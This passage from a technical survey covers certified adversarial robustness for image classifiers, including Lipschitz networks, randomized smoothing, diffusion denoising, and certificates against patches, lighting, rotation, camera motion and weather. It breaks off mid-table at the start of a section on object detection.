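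LipNeXt's two ImageNet networks with 2 billion parameters have the same design and constraint, but the one trained for a target radius of 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and the one trained for a target radius of 1 has 41.0%. The 16-point difference must come from the training settings, mainly the size of the margin used in the loss.

A shortage of data is the other main cause. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a network learns large leads for its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy.

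Prach and Lampert constructed a task that shows why robust learning may need so much more data. All but one of the input's values are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last value is tiny and has the same sign as the label. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last value, but an attacker can erase that value, so a robust learner has to memorize the arbitrary function. With 50,000 examples, as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 input values are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of any learning method below 51%.

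Photographs contain a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert found directions along which CIFAR-10 images barely differ, yet an ordinary network trained on those directions alone was still highly accurate. A robust network cannot rely on such faint information, because a small perturbation can overwrite it. It can therefore be expected to lose some clean accuracy until it learns to extract the same information from larger features, which takes more data.

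## Certificates from voting over noisy copies of an image

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by taking a vote over a network's answers to many noisy copies of it. The vote shares change gradually as the image changes, even where the network's answers change abruptly. Lipschitz networks get their certificates by restricting every layer, which lowers accuracy, but smoothing needs no such restriction. Smoothing has certified a much larger share of ImageNet photographs than the best Lipschitz networks, but each certificate takes thousands of network runs and holds only with high probability.

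### The radius and its proof

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image x, and f classifies the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over all possible noisy copies. Let p be the share of copies that get this class.

Two earlier papers had proved that g is robust, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that p alone can justify. If p is above one half, no l2 change smaller than

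σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The proof works out which base classifier would be worst:

1. An attacker moves the image by a distance r, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that f gives class A to a share p of the original cloud.
2. Class A loses the most votes if it occupies the points that become rarest after the move. How much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the move. The worst f therefore answers "A" everywhere behind a flat cut perpendicular to that direction, and something else in front of it.
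3. The cut lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original image, and so σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the altered one. Class A keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the votes.
4. This share is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves class A with at least 63% of the votes. The flat cut is also the shape that expands least in a Gaussian space, so the proof resembles the arguments that adversarial examples are unavoidable.

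The theorem holds for any f, even a vision transformer, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. It also holds when there are rounding errors inside the network, because f can be the function that the computer actually calculates. However, the theorem requires Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

Smoothing is another way to build a Lipschitz function. Cohen and colleagues cite a later proof that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound comes from the averaging, so the network's layers do not need Lipschitz constraints of their own.

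The certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary when the base classifier is linear, but the true distance can be longer for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier on images it had certified. Perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius changed its answer for 17% of the images, and perturbations of up to twice the radius changed it for 53%. The certified radius was therefore within a factor of two of the true distance for at least half the images.

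A fuller formula also uses the runner-up's share, p₂, and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, then at σ = 0.5 the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.13 and the fuller one gives 0.38. Most experiments use the simpler formula because it only requires an estimate of p.

### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling:

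1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n new copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for p from this count, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true p is lower.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on the true share is about 98.65% and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.11, slightly below the 1.16 that a true share of exactly 99% would give. If all 10,000 agree, the limit is 99.93%, which caps the radius at 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Raising the cap to 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, all in agreement.

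Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. With a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.25. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at radius 3, and clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

A system that needs only the label can use far fewer copies. It returns the top class if a statistical test shows a clear lead over the runner-up, and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, the system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, reached 65% accuracy, and abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%.

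An attacker can exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie, and the system will then often abstain. The certificate guarantees that g's label stays the same within the radius, but not that the system returns a label.

### Cleaning the copies with a diffusion model

At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has an l2 length of about 194, which is 167 times the radius in the example. Ordinary networks rarely see such images in training and classify them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues proposed removing the noise first with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to predict the noise in a picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe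 the procedure:

1. Find the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, and rescale the noisy copy to suit it.
2. Predict all the noise in one step and subtract it.
3. Classify the cleaned image with an ordinary pretrained network.

The certificate stays valid because the diffusion model and the classifier together form the base classifier. Diffusion models normally generate images in many small steps, but denoising in a single step saves computation and keeps errors from building up.

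The cleaned image equals x + σ(ε − ε̂), where σε is the noise added to the original image x and σε̂ is the predicted noise. Errors in the prediction therefore matter more as σ grows, and the cleaned image may contain details absent from the original. Carlini and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by training the classifier on cleaned images. Hedayatnia and colleagues made the training examples harder. For each image, they adjusted the random noise by one gradient step to increase the classifier's error after cleaning, then trained on the result.

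The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by l2 radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) repeated Carlini and colleagues' method with a larger classifier, and the table includes those results. Where a row lists several noise levels, each figure comes from the best level for that radius. All the diffusion results use 10,000 copies per image.

| Method | Noise σ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
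|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning, Cohen and colleagues | 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| Cleaning, Sun and colleagues' repeat | 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% | – |
| Cleaning, Sun and colleagues' repeat | 1 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | – |
| Cleaning, classifier trained on cleaned images | 0.5 or 1 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Cleaning, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 or 1 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

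The last two rows come from the same 100 test images. With so few images, the 95% range for the 64% figure is about 54% to 73%. The 56% figure is for radius 1.5, which is also a demanding requirement because at σ = 0.5, at least 9,997 of 10,000 copies must agree.

Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results a new state of the art, but their ImageNet comparison includes only two versions of Carlini and colleagues' method. It omits DensePure, which cleans each copy in several steps, repeats the process and takes a vote.

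Later work has not clearly improved on these figures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the original image to guide a sequence of denoising steps, and limits the total information that these steps reveal about the image. On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 2, it confirmed the correct answer for 32.0%, compared with 26.8% for Carlini and colleagues' one-step method and 31.2% for DensePure. At σ = 1, the one-step method still did best. These figures are for radius 0, so they do not show whether certified accuracy improves at useful radii.

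Sun and colleagues tried to avoid the compromise over σ by choosing the noise level separately for each image. One smoothed classifier chooses σ, and a second uses that σ to choose the label. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, because the proof requires σ to stay the same throughout the ball. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. At each of these radii, one of the two fixed noise levels in the table did better. But this single system covers the whole range, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2 and σ = 1 certifies much less at small radii.

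### Smoothing compared with Lipschitz networks

At radius 1 on ImageNet, the larger LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues has 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. The smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 has 37% certified accuracy. The classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has 64% certified accuracy and 79% clean accuracy, and even the lower end of the sampling range for its certified accuracy is more than twice LipNeXt's certified accuracy.

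| | LipNeXt | Smoothing with diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 639 million |
| Network runs per certificate | 1 | 10,100 |
| Chance of an overstated radius | none, apart from rounding | up to 0.1% per image |
| Can abstain | no | yes |

Smoothing has the advantage in accuracy because its base classifier can be highly sensitive to its input and it can reuse large pretrained models. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt certified 55.8% at radius 0.42 with 92.7% clean accuracy, while Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 images at radius 0.5 with 75.2% clean accuracy. LipNeXt used extra generated images and a much larger classifier, so this is not a controlled comparison.

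Deterministic methods certify more images against l-infinity changes than voting does. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 1.74 in l2 distance. At an l2 radius of 1.75, the per-image method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.83% of images. SortNet, which limits sensitivity to l-infinity changes directly, certifies 40.39% at 8/255.

### What happens as dimension grows

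An l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d, because an attacker can spread a change evenly over all d values. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an l2 radius of 3, the largest in the table, covers l-infinity changes of only about 2/255. Covering 8/255 would take an l2 radius of 12.2. Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, reaching that radius would require a σ of 3.8, almost four times the range from dark to bright.

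Another kind of noise might seem to offer a way out. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that it does not, as long as the noise is independent and has the same symmetric, continuous distribution for every value. If all we know is that the top class has a share p and the runner-up has the rest, the largest l-infinity radius that any such noise can certify is

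σ/√(2d(1 − p))

At p = 0.99, this upper bound on the radius is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise gives 2.3σ/√d. The best possible noise distribution could therefore increase the radius by a factor of at most about three, and the radius would still shrink as 1/√d.

The proof uses the same difference between random noise and an attack as the earlier example of a classifier that adds up all the values. Noise moves the total by only about σ√d, so an attacker can overturn the vote by changing each value by a few times σ/√d, whatever the noise distribution.

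Kumar and colleagues extended the result to every norm between l2 and l-infinity. For the ls norm, which is the s-th root of the summed s-th powers of the changes, the bound on the certified radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/s). At s = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound does not shrink with d. Uniform noise between −b and b performs much worse, with a certified l-infinity radius always below 2b/d. With b = 0.5 and d = 150,528, that is less than a five-hundredth of a grey level.

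Blum, Dick and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in 2020. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) explain in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that both groups found certification becomes harder as dimension grows for every norm above l2. A certificate that uses only the vote shares cannot avoid the √d penalty for l-infinity changes. A particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees, but proving this requires more information about the classifier than the vote shares.

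### A bound for l2 that appears to shrink

Some papers state that smoothing loses strength with dimension even for l2 changes. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, quote a 2021 theorem that limits the certified l2 radius to

(5/√d) · ρ

where ρ is the radius of a ball around the image that contains very slightly more than a share p of the noise. This seems to contradict the formula of Cohen and colleagues, which does not contain d.

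The two results are compatible because ρ grows with dimension. Gaussian noise in d dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d, so ρ is about σ√d and the bound is about 5σ whatever the dimension. For p = 0.999 and d = 150,528, the bound is 5.03σ, and the formula gives a radius of 3.09σ.

Xia and colleagues plot a bound that falls with dimension, but they set σ to 1/√d, which the theorem does not require. With this choice, the noise on each value shrinks as the image grows, and the radius shrinks with it.

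Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can instead grow with resolution. If a 224 × 224 image is an enlarged 56 × 56 one, averaging each 4 × 4 block reduces independent noise by a factor of four, so the larger image can tolerate four times the noise and get four times the certified radius. But l2 distances between enlarged images grow by the same factor, so the certified radius is no larger relative to those distances. Real high-resolution photographs contain finer detail than enlarged ones, and averaging would remove it.

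### Proposed ways around the limits

Xia and colleagues split each image into two interleaved halves, smooth them separately and add the two sets of vote shares. If the top class has shares p and q in the two halves, the certified radius is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q))

An attacker has to split the change between the halves. An even split gives the shortest total length, which produces the factor of √2. With p = q = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.64 instead of 1.16.

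However, each half contains less information about the image, so its vote share may be lower. For a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves, this loss exactly cancels the gain. Xia and colleagues report improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that real networks lose less. But at a fixed σ, splitting raises the general bound only from about 5σ to 7σ, a constant factor that does not change how the radius scales with dimension.

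Another approach projects images onto a subspace with far fewer dimensions and adds noise only there. Kumari and colleagues credit it with better theoretical guarantees and less computation. The projection removes any part of a change that lies outside the subspace, so the certificate covers a much larger volume. An attacker can still put the whole change inside the subspace, where the l2 radius is no larger for the same σ and p. The √d penalty for l-infinity changes can also remain. If the subspace includes an even brightening of the whole image, as one fitted to photographs is likely to, the projection preserves that change's full l2 length.

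Double sampling collects more information about the base classifier by also measuring its votes under a second, truncated noise distribution. According to Kumari and colleagues, its inventors proved that it can certify l2 radii that grow as √d, which would keep the l-infinity radius from shrinking as the dimension d increases. This growth cannot hold for every base classifier, because the original radius is already exact for linear ones. Double sampling also adds computation.

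A system may also discard some noisy copies, for example those on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting a class's share of these remaining votes into the usual formula can give a false certificate. Suppose a filter discards 90% of the copies and class A gets 90% of the remaining votes. The formula would use p = 0.9, although only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled A. The formula ignores that changing the image can also change the share of copies that pass the filter.

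The simplest counterexample from Khilji and colleagues has one input value and σ = 1. The filter discards noisy values between −1 and 1. Values below −1 get one label, and values above 1 get the other. For an input of −0.1, the first label has 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. They also found label changes inside the claimed radii of a published image classifier with a confidence filter.

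They give two remedies. If the set of accepted copies is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula is valid. Otherwise, the certificate can use each class's share of all copies, including the discarded ones, in the two-class formula. In the counterexample, this gives exactly 0.1. In the earlier example, the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.25 if the remaining 10% of accepted votes go to a single class. For some non-convex filters, a bound on how widely the accepted copies spread gives a larger valid radius. These results make filtering safe to use but do not remove the √d penalty.

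### The cost of the vote

A certificate with 10,000 voting copies takes 10,100 runs of the base classifier, including the first 100. Certifying every picture from one camera at 30 pictures a second would require 303,000 runs a second. Sun and colleagues measured 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing with diffusion on a fast consumer graphics card, which is more than 400 times too slow for that camera. Choosing σ separately for each image raised the time to 22.58 seconds.

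The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how the certified radius depends on the number of copies. If 99% of copies receive the same label, the radius certified at 99.9% confidence is about 58% of its ideal value with 100 copies, 85% with 1,000, 95% with 10,000 and 98% with 100,000. Reducing the number from 100,000 to 1,000 therefore cuts computation by 99% and the radius by about 14%. The radius shrinks more for images with nearly unanimous votes, because the largest radius that can be certified falls from 3.8σ to 2.5σ.

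Park and colleagues mention two other ways to reduce computation while keeping the vote: using fewer copies for easy images, and reusing earlier results when certifying a closely related network. Reuse could help developers who compress a network to run faster in a vehicle, since the old certificates do not automatically apply to the compressed version. The 2026 methods that predict the radius or approve images with a test that needs little computation reduce the work further, but their guarantees are weaker.

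Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy runs with a calculation from a single run. They approximate most of the network with a linear function near the image, estimate how noise would spread the class scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. They report nearly tenfold savings in their main experiments and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

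They describe the resulting certificates as formally valid, but there is serious reason to doubt this. The confidence limit accounts for sampling error in the fitted distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the real vote. The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and noise at σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet picture by about 194. Ordinary networks often misclassify such noisy copies, and an approximation based on the clean image can miss those errors. If it overestimates p, it also overestimates the radius. A sound certificate would need a proven limit on the approximation error for each image.

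## Certificates against stickers, rotation, lighting and camera motion

At an l2 radius of 3, the largest in the ImageNet comparison above, smoothing certified only 29% of images. Everyday physical changes are often much larger than that radius. A sticker that covers 2% of a 224 × 224 colour picture and changes every value beneath it by 0.5 produces an l2 change of about 27. A cloud that darkens the whole picture by five grey levels produces an l2 change of 7.6.

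Certifying larger l2 balls would not solve this. Gaziv and colleagues used l2 changes of 30 to make people see a different animal, so a classifier that ignored every change of that size would often be wrong. But stickers and clouds produce only a tiny fraction of the images in such a ball. Other kinds of proof can use the facts that the sticker leaves 98% of the picture untouched and that a single number describes the cloud's darkening.

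### Stickers

Stickers are usually modeled as a patch attack, in which the attacker chooses one square anywhere in the image and replaces its pixels with anything. A square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, has 37,249 possible positions and far too many possible contents to test one by one. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) can still certify an image against all of them with only 666 runs of an ordinary classifier.

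Their method blanks out parts of the image with masks. By their formula, a 32-pixel patch calls for 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, arranged in six overlapping rows and columns. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is. The system doesn't know which mask that is, so it classifies the image in up to three steps:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all 36 answers agree, return that label.
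2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify again. If all these answers match the answer under the original mask alone, return that label.
3. If no label passes this test, return the majority label from step 1.

To certify a labelled test image, a program classifies the clean image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If all 666 answers are right, no patch of the permitted size can make the system return a wrong label. To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, so each step is safe:

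- Step 1 cannot return a wrong label, because the answer under the covering mask is right and the wrong answers therefore cannot be unanimous.
- Step 2 cannot return a wrong label, because the covering mask is also one of the second masks. It restores the right answer and breaks the agreement.
- Step 3 cannot return a wrong label. If the majority were wrong, the covering mask would be in the minority and all its second-mask answers would be right, so step 2 would already have returned the right label.

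The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so developers can use the most accurate one available. With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, only 0.9 points below the undefended network's. The defence reduces accuracy much less than Gaussian noise or a Lipschitz limit does because most photographs remain recognizable behind a mask. The defence took 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%.

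Developers must know the patch's maximum size, its possible shapes and the number of patches. If they underestimate the size, the proof no longer holds. Allowing for larger patches lowers certified accuracy, to 46.1% for 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels rather than only a square.

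Certifying against several patches is harder still, because the system must cover them all at once. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%. With 36 mask positions, the number of combinations to check rises from 666 for one patch to about 82,000 for two and 145 million for four. It would therefore be very hard to certify a classifier against four strips of tape spread over a stop sign.

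### The best result on ImageNet

The highest published figure for a 2% patch is 75.5%, but it lacks a complete proof. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that six of them each cover the patch wherever it is. If the answers under different masks disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the system returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch position, but not that the vote gives the right label. Suppose an attacked image gets the right answer under the six covering masks and one other mask, and the same wrong answer under all the rest. The right class then has seven votes, not six, so the system returns the majority class, which is wrong.

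The best figure with a full proof appears to be 64.9%, with 82.4% clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues quote these results for a training method called MSGreedyCutout. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) combines improved training of this kind with PatchCleanser's procedure and proof.

Patch certificates can also come from voting. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) runs the network many times, each time on a small part of the image, such as a narrow vertical band, and each run votes for a class. If the bands are 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of the 224 bands, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. Using so little of the image in each run lowers clean accuracy to 69.3% and certified accuracy to 38.3%.

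### Images that already contain a patch

These accuracies were all measured on clean test images, but a camera image may already contain a patch. A PatchCleanser-style check doesn't have the true label, so it has to compare the classifier's labels for the masked images with its label for the unmasked image. If a patch has fooled the classifier on an otherwise certifiable image, the mask that covers the patch restores the right label, so the labels differ and the check fails. The system may still return the right label but cannot certify it.

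*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by using up to four masks at once. It certifies a patched image if there is a mask under which the classifier's answer stays the same however three more masks are added. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, it certified the right label for 35.1% of the ImageNet images on which an actual attack had fooled the classifier. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert's figure fell to 24.8%. The guarantee assumes that the image contains at most one patch and that the patch is of the permitted size, but the system cannot check either assumption.

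Patch certificates for traffic signs depend heavily on how the network is trained. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 German test images with a 2.4% patch. PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of the images with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 60.0% with one trained to cope with masks. This training reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Some signs may be impossible to certify this way, because a mask can hide the digit that distinguishes a speed limit of 30 from one of 80.

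### Lighting and blur

Smoothing can also use a vote over copies with random brightness instead of random pixel noise. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for a range of changes. Brightening a picture by a and then by b is the same as brightening it by a + b. A lighting change of a therefore shifts the whole distribution of random brightness values by a, so the Gaussian theorem gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), which is measured in brightness and does not depend on the number of pixels.

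With σ = 0.4, a class with more than 84.1% of the votes remains the prediction under any brightness change of up to 0.4, or 102 grey levels. A change of 0.4 has an l2 size of 155, about 50 times the largest l2 radius in the smoothing comparison. However, the proof assumes that no value is cut off at full brightness, so the certificate does not cover overexposure. Camera sensors saturate, and if a sign and the sky behind it both turn pure white, the sign can no longer be seen.

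Blur also adds up when measured by the squared radius of the blurring pattern. Blur cannot be negative, so Li and colleagues draw the random amount from an exponential distribution, which lets them certify a larger range than Gaussian noise would. If the average amount is m and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the certified limit is −m·ln(2(1 − p)). With m = 10, certifying a squared radius of 36, or a radius of six pixels, requires 98.6% of the votes.

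### Rotation and interpolation error

Rotations of digital images do not add up exactly. The pixels of a rotated image fall between the original ones, so software interpolates, calculating each new value as a weighted average of four neighbours. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees averages the values twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation by 30 degrees. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to random angles.

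Li and colleagues instead return to pixel noise and cover the range of angles with l2 balls:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles, such as 556 for a CIFAR-10 image.
2. Calculate a limit M on the l2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of these copies. This takes distance measurements at finer steps, and a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the distance can change between them.
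3. Certify each copy with ordinary Gaussian smoothing.
4. If all copies have the same label and every certified radius exceeds M, that label holds for every angle in the range.

The same method works for changes of scale. Certifying an ImageNet image typically takes 200 to 2,000 seconds, even though the program stops sampling each copy as soon as its radius exceeds M.

The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images. The ordinary network has 74.4% clean accuracy, and both attack columns use the strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried.

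| Change | Certified | Same classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, each ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
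| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% and an l2 change of 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |

The certificates for lighting and blur are strong, and these classifiers are far more robust in practice than the ordinary network. For rotation and scaling, the ordinary network does about as well under attack, or better. The pixel noise is the cause, since it lowers the rotation classifier's clean accuracy to 46.2%. Cleaning the noisy copies with a diffusion model would probably help, because step 3 is ordinary smoothing.

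### Camera motion

Rotating a flat picture imitates a camera that rolls about its viewing direction. But when a camera moves forward or sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues extended smoothing to such movements in 2022. Their classifier returns the most common prediction across views from random camera positions near the actual one. Movements along a line add up, as do turns about a fixed axis, so the certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), now in metres for movements and degrees for turns.

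To generate these views, the system needs a point cloud, a dense set of coloured 3D points that describes the scene. A later version adds noise to the pixels instead, but *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) points out that it still requires the point cloud. A vehicle on an unfamiliar street would have to build an accurate one as it drove. The certificate also assumes a fixed scene, so it does not cover a pedestrian who moves while the camera does.

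Hu's group tested these ideas on MetaRoom, a dataset of indoor objects with detailed point clouds. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 verification competition, which included a benchmark based on MetaRoom. The benchmark's images have only 32 × 56 pixels, and its camera movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 46 centimetres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. But the benchmark is for deterministic verifiers, so it does not show how large a camera movement smoothing can certify.

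Durand and colleagues avoid the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat, which is reasonable for a traffic sign or a road marking. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that maps each point of one picture to a point of the other:

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K describes the lens, R is the camera's rotation, t is its translation, and n and d are the surface's direction and distance. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and n and d disappear from the formula, so the scene need not be flat.

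As the camera moves, each pixel value follows a curve. Durand and colleagues fit straight-line limits above and below sampled points of this curve. They use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the curve could cross these limits between samples, and shift the limits outward by that amount. A verifier then checks the network for all pixel values within the limits, which gives a deterministic proof.

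The tests covered 100 images from each of three datasets, with turns of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 metre. Depending on which of the six types of motion was tested, the verifier proved 5% to 73% of the handwritten digits robust and 7% to 83% of the CIFAR-10 images. It proved none of the German traffic signs robust to any type of motion, but it ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign checks, so some of those images may be robust. The traffic-sign networks also came from the verification competition, where no tool proved robustness even to small l-infinity changes.

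Results were similar in aviation. Durand and colleagues studied a network that recognizes whether a runway is visible, and certified 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. The network was not trained for robustness, so better results may be possible, but there is no evidence yet of how much better.

### Weather

Proving robustness to weather requires a formula that generates every image the weather could produce. Haze has a simple formula, in which each pixel value x becomes (1 − ε)x + εc, where c is the colour of the fog and ε its density. *DeepCert* (2021) translates this kind of haze into constraints for a complete verifier, which can then prove that no density up to a chosen limit changes the classifier's answer. The image moves along a straight line as ε grows, so the verifier searches one dimension instead of 150,528.

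Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard physical formula replaces ε with 1 − exp(−βz), where z is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If the fog is even, the formula still has only one unknown, but the proof also needs the distance for every pixel and a bound on the errors in those distances.

Other road conditions differ in how well a short formula can describe them:

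| Condition | Model that a proof could use | What the model omits |
|---|---|---|
| Even fog | Blend with a fog colour | Drifting banks of fog, headlights |
| Cloud or dusk | Brightness and contrast | Shadows, extra sensor noise |
| Small spot of dirt on the lens | Patch of limited size | Large smears, many spots |
| Glare | No comparably short formula | – |
| Rain and snow | No comparably short formula | – |

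Glare saturates part of the sensor and creates patterns that depend on the lens. Each raindrop has its own position and shape, and a drop on the lens bends light from the scene behind it. Li and colleagues tested one of their classifiers on ImageNet photographs with about 20 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. Its accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for a network trained with AugMix, a method that provides no certificates.

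When no formula describes an image change, a neural network can learn the change from examples. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) trains a generator to produce altered images, connects it to the classifier, and verifies the two networks together for a range of generator settings. *GSmooth* (2022) uses a network to approximate complex changes and then applies smoothing. On simple changes such as blur and shifts, its results are similar to those of Li and colleagues. Durand and colleagues describe a method by Hanspal and Lomuscio that verifies the classifier over the internal variables of a learned encoder. This method is very efficient but requires a modified classifier.

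A proof over a generator's settings covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator's training photographs never showed a raindrop in front of a traffic light, the proof may not cover that case. Developers can compare the generator's images with new photographs of rain, but this gives only statistical evidence of how well the generator covers real rain.

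## Certificates for object detection, segmentation and sensor fusion

The certificates described so far protect one label for a whole image. That may be enough for a cropped picture of a traffic sign, but a street scene can contain ten cars, three pedestrians and a sign, and the vehicle has to locate each of them. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) lists attacks on several perception tasks. One patch stops a detector from finding a stop sign, and another makes a detected lane veer to the left.

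### What "unchanged" means for each task

An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel. Other networks estimate distances, and tracking software links the boxes from successive frames so the vehicle can predict where each object will go.

Requiring these outputs to stay exactly the same would be pointless, since a car is no harder to avoid if its box moves by one pixel. A certificate therefore needs a tolerance:

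| Output | What a certificate could guarantee |
|---|---|
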